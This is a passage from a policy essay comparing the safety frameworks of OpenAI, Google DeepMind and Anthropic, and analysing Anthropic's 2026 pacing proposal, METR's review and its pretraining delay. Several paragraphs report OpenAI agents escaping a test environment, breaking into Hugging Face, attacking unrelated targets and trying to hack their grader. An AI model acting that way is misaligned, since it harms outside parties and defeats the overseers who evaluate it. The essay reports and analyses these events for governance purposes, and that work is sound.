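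An attorney general could probably object if OpenAI took the Charter down. Making OpenAI stop competing would be much harder, because a court would have to decide whether a rival was value-aligned and how close it was to AGI. The California memorandum also has no rule about amending the Charter. A more promising legal route may be the requirement that directors consider only the mission, and not shareholders' profits, when deciding on safety and security. The choice of whether to help a safer rival could fall under this requirement, but OpenAI has not publicly explained how it interprets "safety and security". In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026) asked the company to confirm in its first annual report, due that autumn, that the promise still held, and to describe how it had prepared to keep it.

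### Anthropic's pause commitment and its exceptions

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it promised to delay training or releasing a model if the necessary safeguards were not ready. The policy was the first safety framework of its kind, and 11 other companies later adopted similar ones. Anthropic (2026) describes the original design as a set of if-then commitments. If a model could do certain dangerous things, such as help people make biological weapons, Anthropic had to have matching safeguards in place.

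Anthropic called these sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to fill them in once it knew more about the models that would need them. It put ASL-3 into effect in May 2025, mainly to guard against people with modest resources who want chemical or biological weapons.

The pause commitment always had an exception for competitors, and this exception grew wider, according to Williams and Freund's comparison of the texts in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. In 2023 Anthropic said it might loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help to stop it. A footnote in version 2, from October 2024, was broader. It said Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of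 Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then put significant effort into persuading the US government to act.

The 2023 exception would almost never have applied, but the 2024 exception required only that a competitor be careless in ordinary ways. Many readers still thought Anthropic had committed to pausing regardless of what its rivals did.

### Similar clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

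OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. It requires strong safeguards before release for models that reach "High" capability, and also during development for those that reach "Critical" capability. OpenAI says it will halt further development until it has specified the safeguards for the "Critical" level.

OpenAI may relax these requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

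This exception makes most sense for misuse. If criminals can already get help with a weapon from a rival's model, they lose little when OpenAI's model refuses. The exception makes much less sense for systems that might act against their own developers, because a second uncontrolled system adds its own danger. The requirement not to increase overall risk should rule out relaxing safeguards for such systems, but OpenAI itself judges whether the requirement is met.

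Google DeepMind uses looser wording. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it describes some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they protect society only if every relevant developer uses them. It adds that its adoption of the framework's protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. A competitor could not tell from this wording how many companies would have to act before Google DeepMind did.

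OpenAI's framework came under strain in 2026 for reasons unrelated to its rivals' safeguards. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that a new model, Astra, had come close to the Critical threshold for hacking. OpenAI paused some of its training but restarted its largest run on August 28. In September the group Not For Private Gain noted that OpenAI had classed Astra as Critical, although the framework, unchanged since April 2025, did not specify the safeguards for such a model. The group thought OpenAI was improvising them.

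The episode also helps explain why developers care whether their rivals take the same precautions. Constantin estimates that OpenAI's new monitoring requires about 20% more computing power. Scott Alexander estimated that modest safety rules would cost 1 or 2% as much as training. The two figures may be shares of different totals, but a company that expects to spend anything like 20% on precautions has a strong interest in what its competitors are spending.

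None of these promises has much legal force. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but OpenAI and Anthropic have written separate documents to meet their legal duties. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's compliance document, published in May 2026, leaves out the promise to stop development at the Critical threshold. A company that breaks a promise found only in its voluntary framework mainly risks its reputation.

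### Why Anthropic rewrote its policy

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced its policy with version 3 and withdrew the general commitment to pause. It argued that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. It said that if a careful company stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

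The company also gave practical reasons. It had expected its thresholds to produce clear warnings that would persuade other companies and governments to act, but the test results were ambiguous. Because its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, yet it could not show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to settle the matter, but the results were still unclear, and more capable models were available by the time such studies ended. Meanwhile, the US government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety rules.

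Version 3 separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises to keep its ASL-3 protections, publish a Risk Report every three to six months, and publicly grade itself against a list of safety goals that it does not call hard commitments. It recommends that any developer of very dangerous systems make a strong argument that those systems will not cause a catastrophe. Anthropic will follow its recommendations for the industry only under certain conditions.

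Williams and Freund point out that under version 2, Anthropic started with strong safeguards for future models and could lower them if competitors were careless. Under version 3, it starts with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

The precautions companies start with can affect the ones they end up with, even if nobody's preferences change. Two equally capable companies might each be willing to take strong precautions if the other does. If both follow version 2, they start with strong precautions and neither has a reason to lower them. If both follow version 3, they start with weaker ones, and neither has to strengthen them until the other has. Either company could still choose to go first under version 3, and Anthropic says it broadly expects to lead the industry in reducing risks, but the commitment to match rivals would not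 require it to lead.

### What Appendix A requires

Appendix A of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, effective July 8, 2026) covers three conditions: a clear lead, rivals with strong safety measures, and a rival's safeguard that Anthropic could copy. Only the first two can require a delay, and they apply only to "highly capable" models.

Anthropic considers a model highly capable if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic will also consider the threshold met if the pace of AI progress doubles, fitting two years of progress into one, and automated research is a plausible reason for much of the increase. In Anthropic's example, if a normal year's improvements are worth a ninefold increase in computing power, a doubled year's are worth an 81-fold increase.

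The working test in version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (February 2026) was whether a model could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. In July, Anthropic changed this definition to specify that progress must actually speed up. If AI only offsets a slowdown from other causes, this part of the threshold is not met, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Anthropic reasons that a steady trend is less reason to expect a sudden acceleration. But under this rule, AI could be doing a great deal of Anthropic's research before Appendix A requires any delay.

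The commitment for a clear lead applies when Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. Anthropic must then delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. The obligation ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Suppose it is 12 months ahead and regards anything over three months as significant. If its rivals keep up their pace, it would have to delay for up to nine months, after which it could continue without the argument.

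Anthropic must also delay if every competitor that has a highly capable model, or soon will, can make a strong safety argument of its own. It must then wait until it at least matches their overall level of risk reduction. This condition is hard to meet because one careless competitor releases Anthropic from the obligation, even if the others are very careful. If five competitors have or will soon have highly capable models, and each independently has an 80% chance of making a strong safety argument, the chance that all five do is about 33%.

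The remaining commitment applies when a competitor has a safeguard that is significantly better than Anthropic's and would cost Anthropic no more than it cost the competitor. Anthropic will then make "a significant effort" to match the result, but need not delay anything. This commitment covers all of Anthropic's models, so it can have an effect long before anyone automates AI research. It works best if developers publish their safety methods, because Anthropic could then see how well a safeguard works and what it costs.

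In April 2026, Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer even in cases that Appendix A does not cover.

### Security at level 4 as a recommendation

Version 3 also changed Anthropic's security commitment. Under the old policy, the next step was RAND's level 4, which should usually stop leading state hackers in their ordinary operations. Anthropic now includes that level in its recommendations to the industry, for models that could help design novel chemical or biological weapons and for highly capable models.

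Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3, has explained why he wanted this change. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to protect its models from state-backed attackers in that time without pausing development, possibly for years, or restricting the models' use so tightly that the effect would be similar. Anthropic's announcement supports the change by citing RAND's view that nobody can yet reach level 5. This is a good reason not to promise level 5, but it does not show that level 4 was out of reach.

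There is also a case for treating security as a collective problem. If five companies have similar models and one is easy to rob, strong security at the other four does little to stop a thief from getting such a model. This argument is weakest for a company with a long lead, because nobody else has a comparable model to steal. Appendix A partly allows for this. If Anthropic is clearly leading, it has to make an argument along the lines of its industry recommendations, which for a highly capable model would probably mean security at about level 4. The old requirement therefore applies again, as long as Anthropic acknowledges that it is well ahead.

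The recommended level also depends on who might steal the weights. Anthropic wants developers to defend against the strongest plausible attackers that are not part of a credible, industry-wide safety regime. Companies inside the regime "would not need to be treated as threats to each other's model weights". If one member stole another's model, the rules would still require the thief to test the model, restrict its use and guard it. The victim would suffer a commercial loss, but the theft would add much less to the risk of catastrophe than theft by an outsider would.

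A regime that included the most capable states could therefore make adequate security much cheaper. It would have to detect members that broke the rules and stop members from stealing a model and then leaving. A member that stole another's model would also have to guard it against outsiders at least as well as the original owner did.

### The documents applied to four positions

Suppose a developer is about to build a system that passes the thresholds in all these documents. The table shows what each would require.

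| The developer's position | OpenAI's Charter | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Google DeepMind's framework | Anthropic's policy, version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A year ahead | Nothing, since no rival is closer to AGI | Full safeguards, and a halt at Critical until OpenAI has specified them | Recommended safeguards, perhaps only if others adopt them | Delay until the safety argument is strong or the lead is no longer significant |
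| Tied | Unclear | Full safeguards, unless the rival has released a comparable system without them | Depends partly on what others adopt | Match the rivals, with a delay if necessary, but only if all of them are careful |
| Behind a careful rival | Stop competing and help | Full safeguards | More reason to adopt the safeguards | Match the rival, with a delay if necessary, unless another close rival is careless |
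| Behind a careless rival | Nothing | May weaken safeguards, but must keep them stronger than the rival's | May decline to adopt some safeguards | No required delay |

Even a year's lead may not be enough to trigger Anthropic's commitment, because Anthropic does not define "soon". If it expects a competitor to reach the threshold in 12 months, it could reasonably call that "soon", especially when AI is speeding up research.

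The documents differ most on what a developer behind a careful rival should do. OpenAI's Charter would have the follower give up its own attempt, while Anthropic's policy lets it continue as long as it is equally careful. In the 2013 race model, the leader gains only if the follower slows down or becomes less hostile to losing, so the follower's precautions alone do not give the leader more time. Matching the leader's safety may slow the follower somewhat, but the Charter's approach would help the leader more. It also requires a far larger sacrifice, which may be why no developer is known to have made it.

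None of the commitments in Appendix A requires Anthropic to delay if it is behind a rival that cannot make a strong safety argument. If that rival has one excellent safeguard, Anthropic should try to match it, but need not wait until it has done so. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing, but it could still decide to continue.

Anthropic would still have to account for the decision. If it justifies going ahead partly by citing the dangers that other companies already create, it must compare its models and safeguards with theirs in its Risk Report, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If this comparison plays a major part in the decision, the report must be approved by both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors. These rules make it harder for Anthropic to use a careless rival as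 an excuse without telling anyone, but they don't make the system any safer.

Anthropic set no firm rule for the situation where one would require the most sacrifice and its benefit would be least certain. A pause might leave a careless rival in the lead, or it might persuade a government that the danger was real. Anthropic chose to decide when the time came, so outsiders cannot predict what it would do, and the rival has no promise of restraint to respond to.

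### The dispute over the withdrawn promise

Some critics accepted that Anthropic might have good reasons to continue but objected that it had broken its word. Anthropic had described the old policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Critics said its employees had also presented the policy as binding in private conversations, and that people had relied on it when deciding where to work. They argued that a company hasn't really promised to pause if it can withdraw the promise once pausing looks unattractive.

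Karnofsky agreed, with regret, that the original policy had given too strong an impression of a unilateral commitment. He had helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023, and said that a large voluntary pause was never one of his main aims. He wanted the policies to push companies to build safeguards, to test rules that governments might later adopt, and to build agreement about the risks. The early proposals also mentioned escape clauses in case competitors were careless.

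Karnofsky's stronger argument is about how the old policy worked in practice. He thinks it succeeded when it set a difficult goal that staff could reach, such as making it much harder to trick Anthropic's models into helping with biological weapons. He doubts that the many departments involved would have cooperated without the policy. But the requirements for later models were so demanding that an honest finding of high risk could have stopped the company. This gave staff a reason to argue that a model was still below the threshold, and it put pressure on the people who were supposed to measure the risk.

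He also doubted that a pause by one company would persuade anyone. He expected it to make Anthropic look alarmist while helping other developers raise money and hire staff. He did not consider the contest a true prisoner's dilemma, because some companies near the frontier would see a rival's pause as an opportunity even if they were sure it would last. He thought a unilateral pause could be right in some future circumstances, but that nobody could yet describe them well enough to write a rule. He did not believe that any frontier company would slow down significantly because of a policy like this.

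Williams and Freund work at the Centre for the Governance of AI but were giving their own views. They reacted badly to version 3 at first, mainly because withdrawing the commitment made it more likely that Anthropic would release a model with unacceptable risks. They became more favourable after studying it. They think Anthropic could have kept the commitment and fallen behind, kept it and used the escape clause, or dropped it openly. They prefer the last, partly because the escape clause would have tempted the company to understate how much risk it was adding. They also thought Anthropic had been unlikely to pause under the old policy.

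They still had several criticisms. They warned that companies that had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's might now weaken them without adding comparable reports. They said Anthropic could have promised a minimum level of staff or spending for its safety goals, regardless of what its rivals did. They also argued that if the problem is collective action, Anthropic should have been pressing governments harder for rules that bind everyone.

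The case for honesty is persuasive if Anthropic would never have kept the promise. But a promise can change what a company does before it has to decide whether to keep it, as Karnofsky's own example of biological safeguards shows. Managers who believe that a missing safeguard will delay a launch have a strong reason to fund it early. In Version 3, Anthropic tries to keep this pressure by setting public goals, but missing one causes some embarrassment without delaying a launch.

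Anthropic can also keep changing the terms. It published nine versions of the policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. In May 2025, the same month it put ASL-3 into effect, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state. It argued that the dangers in question did not depend much on theft by employees. That may be right, but when a company revises a standard just as it begins to apply, it is hard for outsiders to tell whether the company learned something or found the standard inconvenient.

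Appendix A is especially open to this problem because Anthropic judges its own lead and decides what counts as "clear evidence", a "significant lead" and a "strong argument". Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether a case applies, and the commitments require no delay when the evidence is unclear. Karnofsky describes them mainly as a signal of intentions. He thinks their benefits and drawbacks are both small, because a developer can learn very little about its rivals' private models and safeguards.

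Anthropic must obtain outside review when a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits too much for readers to judge its conclusions. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review. At least 200 employees must receive the full report, and Anthropic has promised not to use its contracts to stop staff from raising safety concerns in public. Reviewers and employees could challenge a false account of Anthropic's own models, but most would know little more than its executives about what competitors were hiding.

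Anthropic's commercial claims may provide another check. Anthropic has good reasons to tell customers and investors that its models are the best available, but under Appendix A, admitting a lead can oblige it to stop. If it advertised a long lead in the most capable systems while reporting that it had no clear evidence of one, its employees and the public could ask it to explain the difference.

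## 2026: What Anthropic did when it found itself in front

Anthropic at first wanted to work at the frontier without moving the public frontier forward. By 2026 it was selling some of the world's most capable models, AI was speeding up work on their successors, and Dario Amodei was asking the whole industry to slow down.

### What Anthropic had said about leading

Anthropic's published statements committed it to very little. *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explained why Anthropic had held back the first Claude and why it generally did not publish its capabilities research. It described the company's practices and aims, but Anthropic did not promise that it would never sell the best model available.

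Some people believed they had heard a firmer promise in private. When Claude 3 came out in March 2024, users of the forum LessWrong reported that Dustin Moskovitz, an early Anthropic investor, had understood from Amodei that the company would not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch. This account is second-hand, and a listener can easily mistake an intention for a commitment.

Anthropic gave other investors a different impression. In April 2023 TechCrunch described a fundraising document in which the company predicted that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". If Anthropic believed this, it had a strong reason to be among the leaders by then, because a company that fell behind would lose both its customers and its influence over safety.

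In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei defends leading as part of a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic adopts a responsible practice and competition for staff and customers pushes other companies to copy it. He distinguishes this from building safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. When recruits tell him they joined because of such a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few do, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He thinks the method works best for the leading company, but admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

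In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that Anthropic is running two races at once, one to superintelligence and one to better safety practices, and that it draws its rivals into both. He considers this a bad trade because he thinks even the industry's best practices are far from adequate. He also notes Amodei's concession that a company in second place can still set an example. If a follower has most of a leader's influence, Anthropic could slow down somewhat and still influence other companies almost as much. Amodei answers that Anthropic has often given up revenue or parts of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that it has sometimes done so, but not always.

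### How far ahead Anthropic was

The strongest evidence for an Anthropic lead is in sales. Todd calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- to fourfold. At those rates, the ratio of Anthropic's revenue to OpenAI's roughly triples each year. But revenue also depends on prices, reliability and choice of market, so a company can have the fastest-growing sales without having the most capable model.

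Public test scores also put Anthropic at or near the front. In Raschka's comparison of open and closed models, Claude Fable 5.1 was the first public model to match the level the best open-weight model had reached by December 2026. Outsiders could not compare Anthropic's and OpenAI's stronger, unreleased models.

Amodei wrote in November that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". By then, OpenAI had classed its Astra model as Critical for hacking. Anthropic was therefore probably ahead commercially and, at times, in the models it sold, with rivals close enough to overtake it within one model generation.

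### The restricted release of Claude Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company did not release it to the general public. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to about a dozen partners, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It wanted them to fix flaws before attackers had a comparable model. Restricting access also helped Anthropic commercially by keeping out customers who might have distilled the model.

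For this policy to work, Anthropic only had to be ahead of the models that attackers could already use. Withholding a model gives defenders no extra time if criminals can buy an equally capable one elsewhere. An unreleased model at OpenAI would not have helped criminals, so a follower could have adopted the same policy if the leader had kept its own model private.

Anthropic's rivals caught up quickly. OpenAI began selling GPT-5.5 later in April. The UK's AI Security Institute tested it and Mythos Preview and found them about equally capable at hacking. Attackers still did not get an equally capable model without safeguards, because OpenAI could refuse dangerous requests and close accounts. But the defenders' head start now depended on those safeguards as well as on Anthropic's restraint.

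*'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) says that in June the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for 20 days and then restricted access to OpenAI's as well. The government could limit both companies, which neither company could do alone.

Defenders had more time before open-weight models caught up. Barry estimated that these models were six to seven months behind on hacking, which would put an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview in October or November 2026. Once people have downloaded such a model, nobody can revoke their access to it.

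Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that by the end of November Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect and block dangerous requests. The pause delayed some launches. Waiting costs a company more when rivals have similar models on sale, so this pause is better evidence of a safety motive than the same pause would be from a company a year ahead.

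### Amodei's plan to pace the frontier

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of pretraining research there and at OpenAI. He wrote in a post that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (quoted in Mok, 2026, *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*). Four days later, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

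Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. First, he wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. Second, he was alarmed that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over much of the internet's machinery and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He said that less serious incidents had happened at Anthropic and elsewhere, and that every frontier company should act as if the OpenAI incident had been its own.

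He used "pacing" to mean giving companies enough time to align and safeguard their models, and giving outsiders enough time to confirm that they had done so, without stopping training or technical progress. His plan had three steps. First, each frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, who are outside inspectors with access like an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with help from governments because competition law makes some of this difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as each side could verify compliance. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately and unconditionally, but the others needed its rivals or governments to act.

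As Bauschard (2026) explains in *The Race to What?*, Amodei also put a limit on the plan, arguing that democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slow down by more, those projects could pull ahead. He expected a leading Chinese project to take alignment risks that American companies were trying to prevent, and to gain the power to dominate democracies militarily even if it avoided an accident.

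A joint slowdown would let American companies use the country's lead over China, which is longer than any one company's lead over the next. Suppose three American companies are each two months apart and the nearest Chinese company is eight months behind the first. If the leader stops alone, another American company catches up after two months. If all three stop together, the Chinese company takes eight months to catch up with the leader, and the three stay in the same order relative to each other.

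However, the limit allows less time than Amodei wanted. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but in July Anthropic's head of national security policy had estimated the American lead at six to nine months. The plan could provide the extra time only if chip controls lengthened the lead or China slowed down too. Amodei asked for both. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he urged Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to block smuggling and remote access to foreign data centres. China's commerce ministry denounced the essay two days after it appeared.

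A government that hears both requests has reason to doubt that the offer is fair. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. There has still been some cooperation. In his November essay, Amodei praised the White House for setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

### The measurement of Anthropic's pace

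When Amodei called for a slowdown, METR was already examining whether Anthropic was speeding up. Between August 12 and October 29, METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. It published its conclusions on November 5, two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading. The main finding, reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier.

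The estimate comes from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores since October 2025 had risen at 1.9 times the rate of the previous 19 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave ratios between 1.1 and 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic had understated its earlier progress or because it tunes its models less closely to the tests. The claim that progress sped up is therefore fairly well supported, though it is less certain that the rate doubled.

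METR was confident that growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, though it considered this very uncertain. It also found no shortage of computing power or data holding Anthropic back. The finding applies mainly to well-specified tasks, which a computer can grade, and progress on work that is harder to define may have been slower. Because Anthropic redacted most of METR's key evidence, outsiders cannot easily check these conclusions.

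METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models had been low. But it thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. According to Chan and Huamani, METR also judged that Anthropic's public August report understated the acceleration under way at the time.

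These findings support the diagnosis in Amodei's September essay, in which he named faster progress as a reason to slow down. They also mean he was asking the industry to slow down while his own company was speeding up.

### The delay announced on 30 November

In the November essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the start of pretraining for its next generation of models from November to January. He described the delay of at least six weeks as a precaution, not a response to a security incident. The company wanted to better protect the next model's weights and improve its alignment, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January.

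Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It was now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders from the teams that build its models (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). It had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

Amodei also announced an experiment. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it in research aimed at making future models more capable. This gives the company time to find faults in the model before using it to help build its successor. Other research can continue with older models.

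He asked Congress for a much longer waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend. He also wanted companies to assess risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using one internally, and to accept mandatory outside testing and embedded evaluators. Under his proposal, the government could block a release or an internal training run that posed an unacceptable risk.

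The difference between 14 days and 90 days partly reflects Anthropic's position. A company that is three months ahead would lose about 15% of its lead in a 14-day halt and nearly all of it in a 90-day halt. The waiting period stops only some research, so the actual loss would be smaller, but a company acting alone still has reason to choose a short one. A law that applied the same wait to every American developer would hardly change how they rank against each other.

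The delay is also small compared with the acceleration. Suppose Anthropic now makes two years' progress in one year, as METR's central estimate implies. If it stopped all capabilities work for six weeks, it would still make as much progress that year as it used to make in about 92 weeks, instead of 104. In fact it stopped much less than that, because its researchers could keep improving methods while pretraining was on hold.

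### Whether Anthropic's policy required the delay

Appendix A of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy can require the company to delay if it has a clear lead. By late November this possibility was no longer remote. Constantin reports that Anthropic had said some weeks earlier that it met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. The remaining question was whether it had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have a comparable model.

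Anthropic's statements suggest that it did not think it had the kind of lead that would require a delay. Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That closeness is also a reason to doubt that Anthropic has such a lead. Amodei presented the measures as voluntary first steps towards the law he was proposing.

The terms of the delay fit this reading too. Appendix A would have required Anthropic to delay both development and release, but in November it delayed only one stage of training, and it will decide whether to resume by judging its own progress on security and alignment. This looks more like the kind of pause described in its broader April statement, which covered cases that Appendix A does not.

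Anthropic had therefore slowed down by choice. This is some evidence against the view that no company will slow down unless forced. But a voluntary delay gives outsiders little to rely on, because Anthropic chose its length and can decide when it is over.

### Whether the delay was long enough

Many critics who wanted Anthropic to slow down thought it had done too little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, welcomed the essay but estimated that the pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thought his model slightly understated the effect. The 14-day wait would do more if Anthropic kept applying it as AI took over research. It would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four, because it would delay each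 new model's contribution to the next. A single delay in pretraining leaves research running.

By the same method, Lifland estimated that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. That is much longer than the American lead, so it would probably require an agreement with China. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risk very small while development continues. Someone who agrees with Amodei may see six weeks as a useful start, while someone who agrees with Lifland will see it as practice for a much longer slowdown.

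Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, was harsher. He compared the industry to a car driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and said Amodei was offering to slow to 85 when the car needed to stop. He assumed, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude would separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the dangerous stage, so six 14-day waits would total 84 days. A wait that short might be enough to find a fault, but probably not to solve a difficult research problem.

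Amodei replied that the waiting period is an experiment that may grow longer, and that a complete pause would be neither feasible nor desirable. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Critics now know what would change his mind, but this condition is much stricter than believing that nobody yet knows how to build AI safely.

The announcement does not seem to have hurt Anthropic with investors. Nolan reports that its shares rose about 7% when the market opened, though they may have risen for other reasons, and Anthropic may still lose sales to rivals. But the company announced the delay 11 days after its shares went on sale. The delay would have been better evidence that Anthropic was willing to make sacrifices if the company had announced it before the sale.

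### Whether slowing down helps China

Others objected to any slowdown. *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026), published four days after the September essay, sided with President Trump, who had spent the week posting about the need to win. The objection is serious against a joint slowdown, because every American company would give up time and China might not.

That argument is much weaker against what Anthropic did in November. America's lead over China is the lead of its best company, and OpenAI and Google did not have to stop when Anthropic did. If Anthropic is two months ahead of the next American company, its delay can shorten the national lead by at most two months, however long the delay lasts.

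*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) also answers the objection to a joint slowdown. Parrack argues that America's real advantage over China is having about nine times as much computing power for AI, rather than a research lead of a few months. As AI does more of the research, research capacity depends increasingly on computing power, so the country with more of it could speed up again after a pause. The argument depends on the chip controls working. Parrack also considers whether China might pool its computing power while American companies keep theirs divided.

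Bauschard questions the goal of an American lead. He agrees that America cannot simply stop while China continues, but says Amodei never explains what a lead in AI would consist of or how a slightly better model would produce military domination, when drones also need factories, minerals and energy. He sees a contradiction in warning that AI may escape human control while assuming that it would obey whichever government led. He adds that a very large American lead could tempt Beijing to act before the advantage became permanent.

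Some Chinese developers distrust Anthropic as much as Amodei distrusts their government. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a blog post that DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu wrote after DeepSeek released a new model on September 13. Liu especially did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI, and thought such systems should be open and cheap for everyone. He expected AI to surpass him in his speciality within a year, but saw no point in holding back because other companies would continue anyway. In the 2013 race model, this kind of distrust leads the front-runner to take fewer safety precautions.

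### Who should set the pace

Before either essay appeared, critics had accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, in which an industry turns the rules meant to restrain it to its own benefit. An opinion piece in The Daily Wire argued that the company was using the Chinese threat to justify regulation that would entrench its position and hurt American start-ups and universities.

Some of Amodei's proposals are evidence against the view that Anthropic mainly wants favourable rules. He wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he does not want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. A company with that aim would be more likely to ask for a single national standard and protection from lawsuits. But a law that slows every company equally protects whoever is in front. Amodei presented this as an advantage, writing that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without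 sacrificing commercial advantage". Anthropic may be right that the public needs such a law even if the company benefits from it.

Karpf (2026) argues in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the problem would remain even if Amodei were sincere. He argues that Amodei's moral concerns and self-interest cannot be aligned, and points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the share sale. He also rejects the comparison between embedded evaluators and bank supervisors, because a bank that defies its supervisors faces serious government penalties, while a company that ignores METR does not.

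METR's November reports support both sides of this argument. METR published an unwelcome finding shortly before the share sale and said that Anthropic's public report had understated the acceleration. But it could not publish most of its best evidence or order the company to do anything. Amodei later asked for a government power to block training and releases. If Congress agreed, that power would supply the penalty that Anthropic's voluntary measures lacked.

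Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, proposes that an independent citizens' assembly representing humanity's diversity should decide how fast frontier AI advances, rather than companies or national governments. Amodei agrees that society must have a say, and expects a slower pace to leave more time for public debate. But his plan starts from what the leading companies and their governments will accept, whereas a citizens' assembly might decide that the leader should stop.

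On the day of Anthropic's stock market debut, more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters called for a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. Coxon spoke at the protest. Days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research charity, had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Much of this criticism came from the community that had once thought its best hope was for a careful developer to lead.

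### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind responded

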